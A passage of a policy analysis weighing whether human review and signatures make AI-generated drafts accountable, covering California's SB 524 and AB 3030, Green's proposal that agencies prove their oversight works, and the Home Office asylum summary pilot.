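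The reply is convincing for SB 524, because the first draft shows whether the software or the officer wrote a false sentence. It is much weaker for AB 3030, which requires no record of the review and removes the patient's notice that AI was involved. The reply also does not show that responsibility makes people check better, and the research Macnamara cites suggests it may not. Signatures may therefore help more with correcting errors than with preventing them.

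Under Green's alternative, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review and approve the agency's case before the algorithm could be adopted. The Home Office would have had to show how many faulty asylum summaries its officials catch, which its pilot largely did not test.
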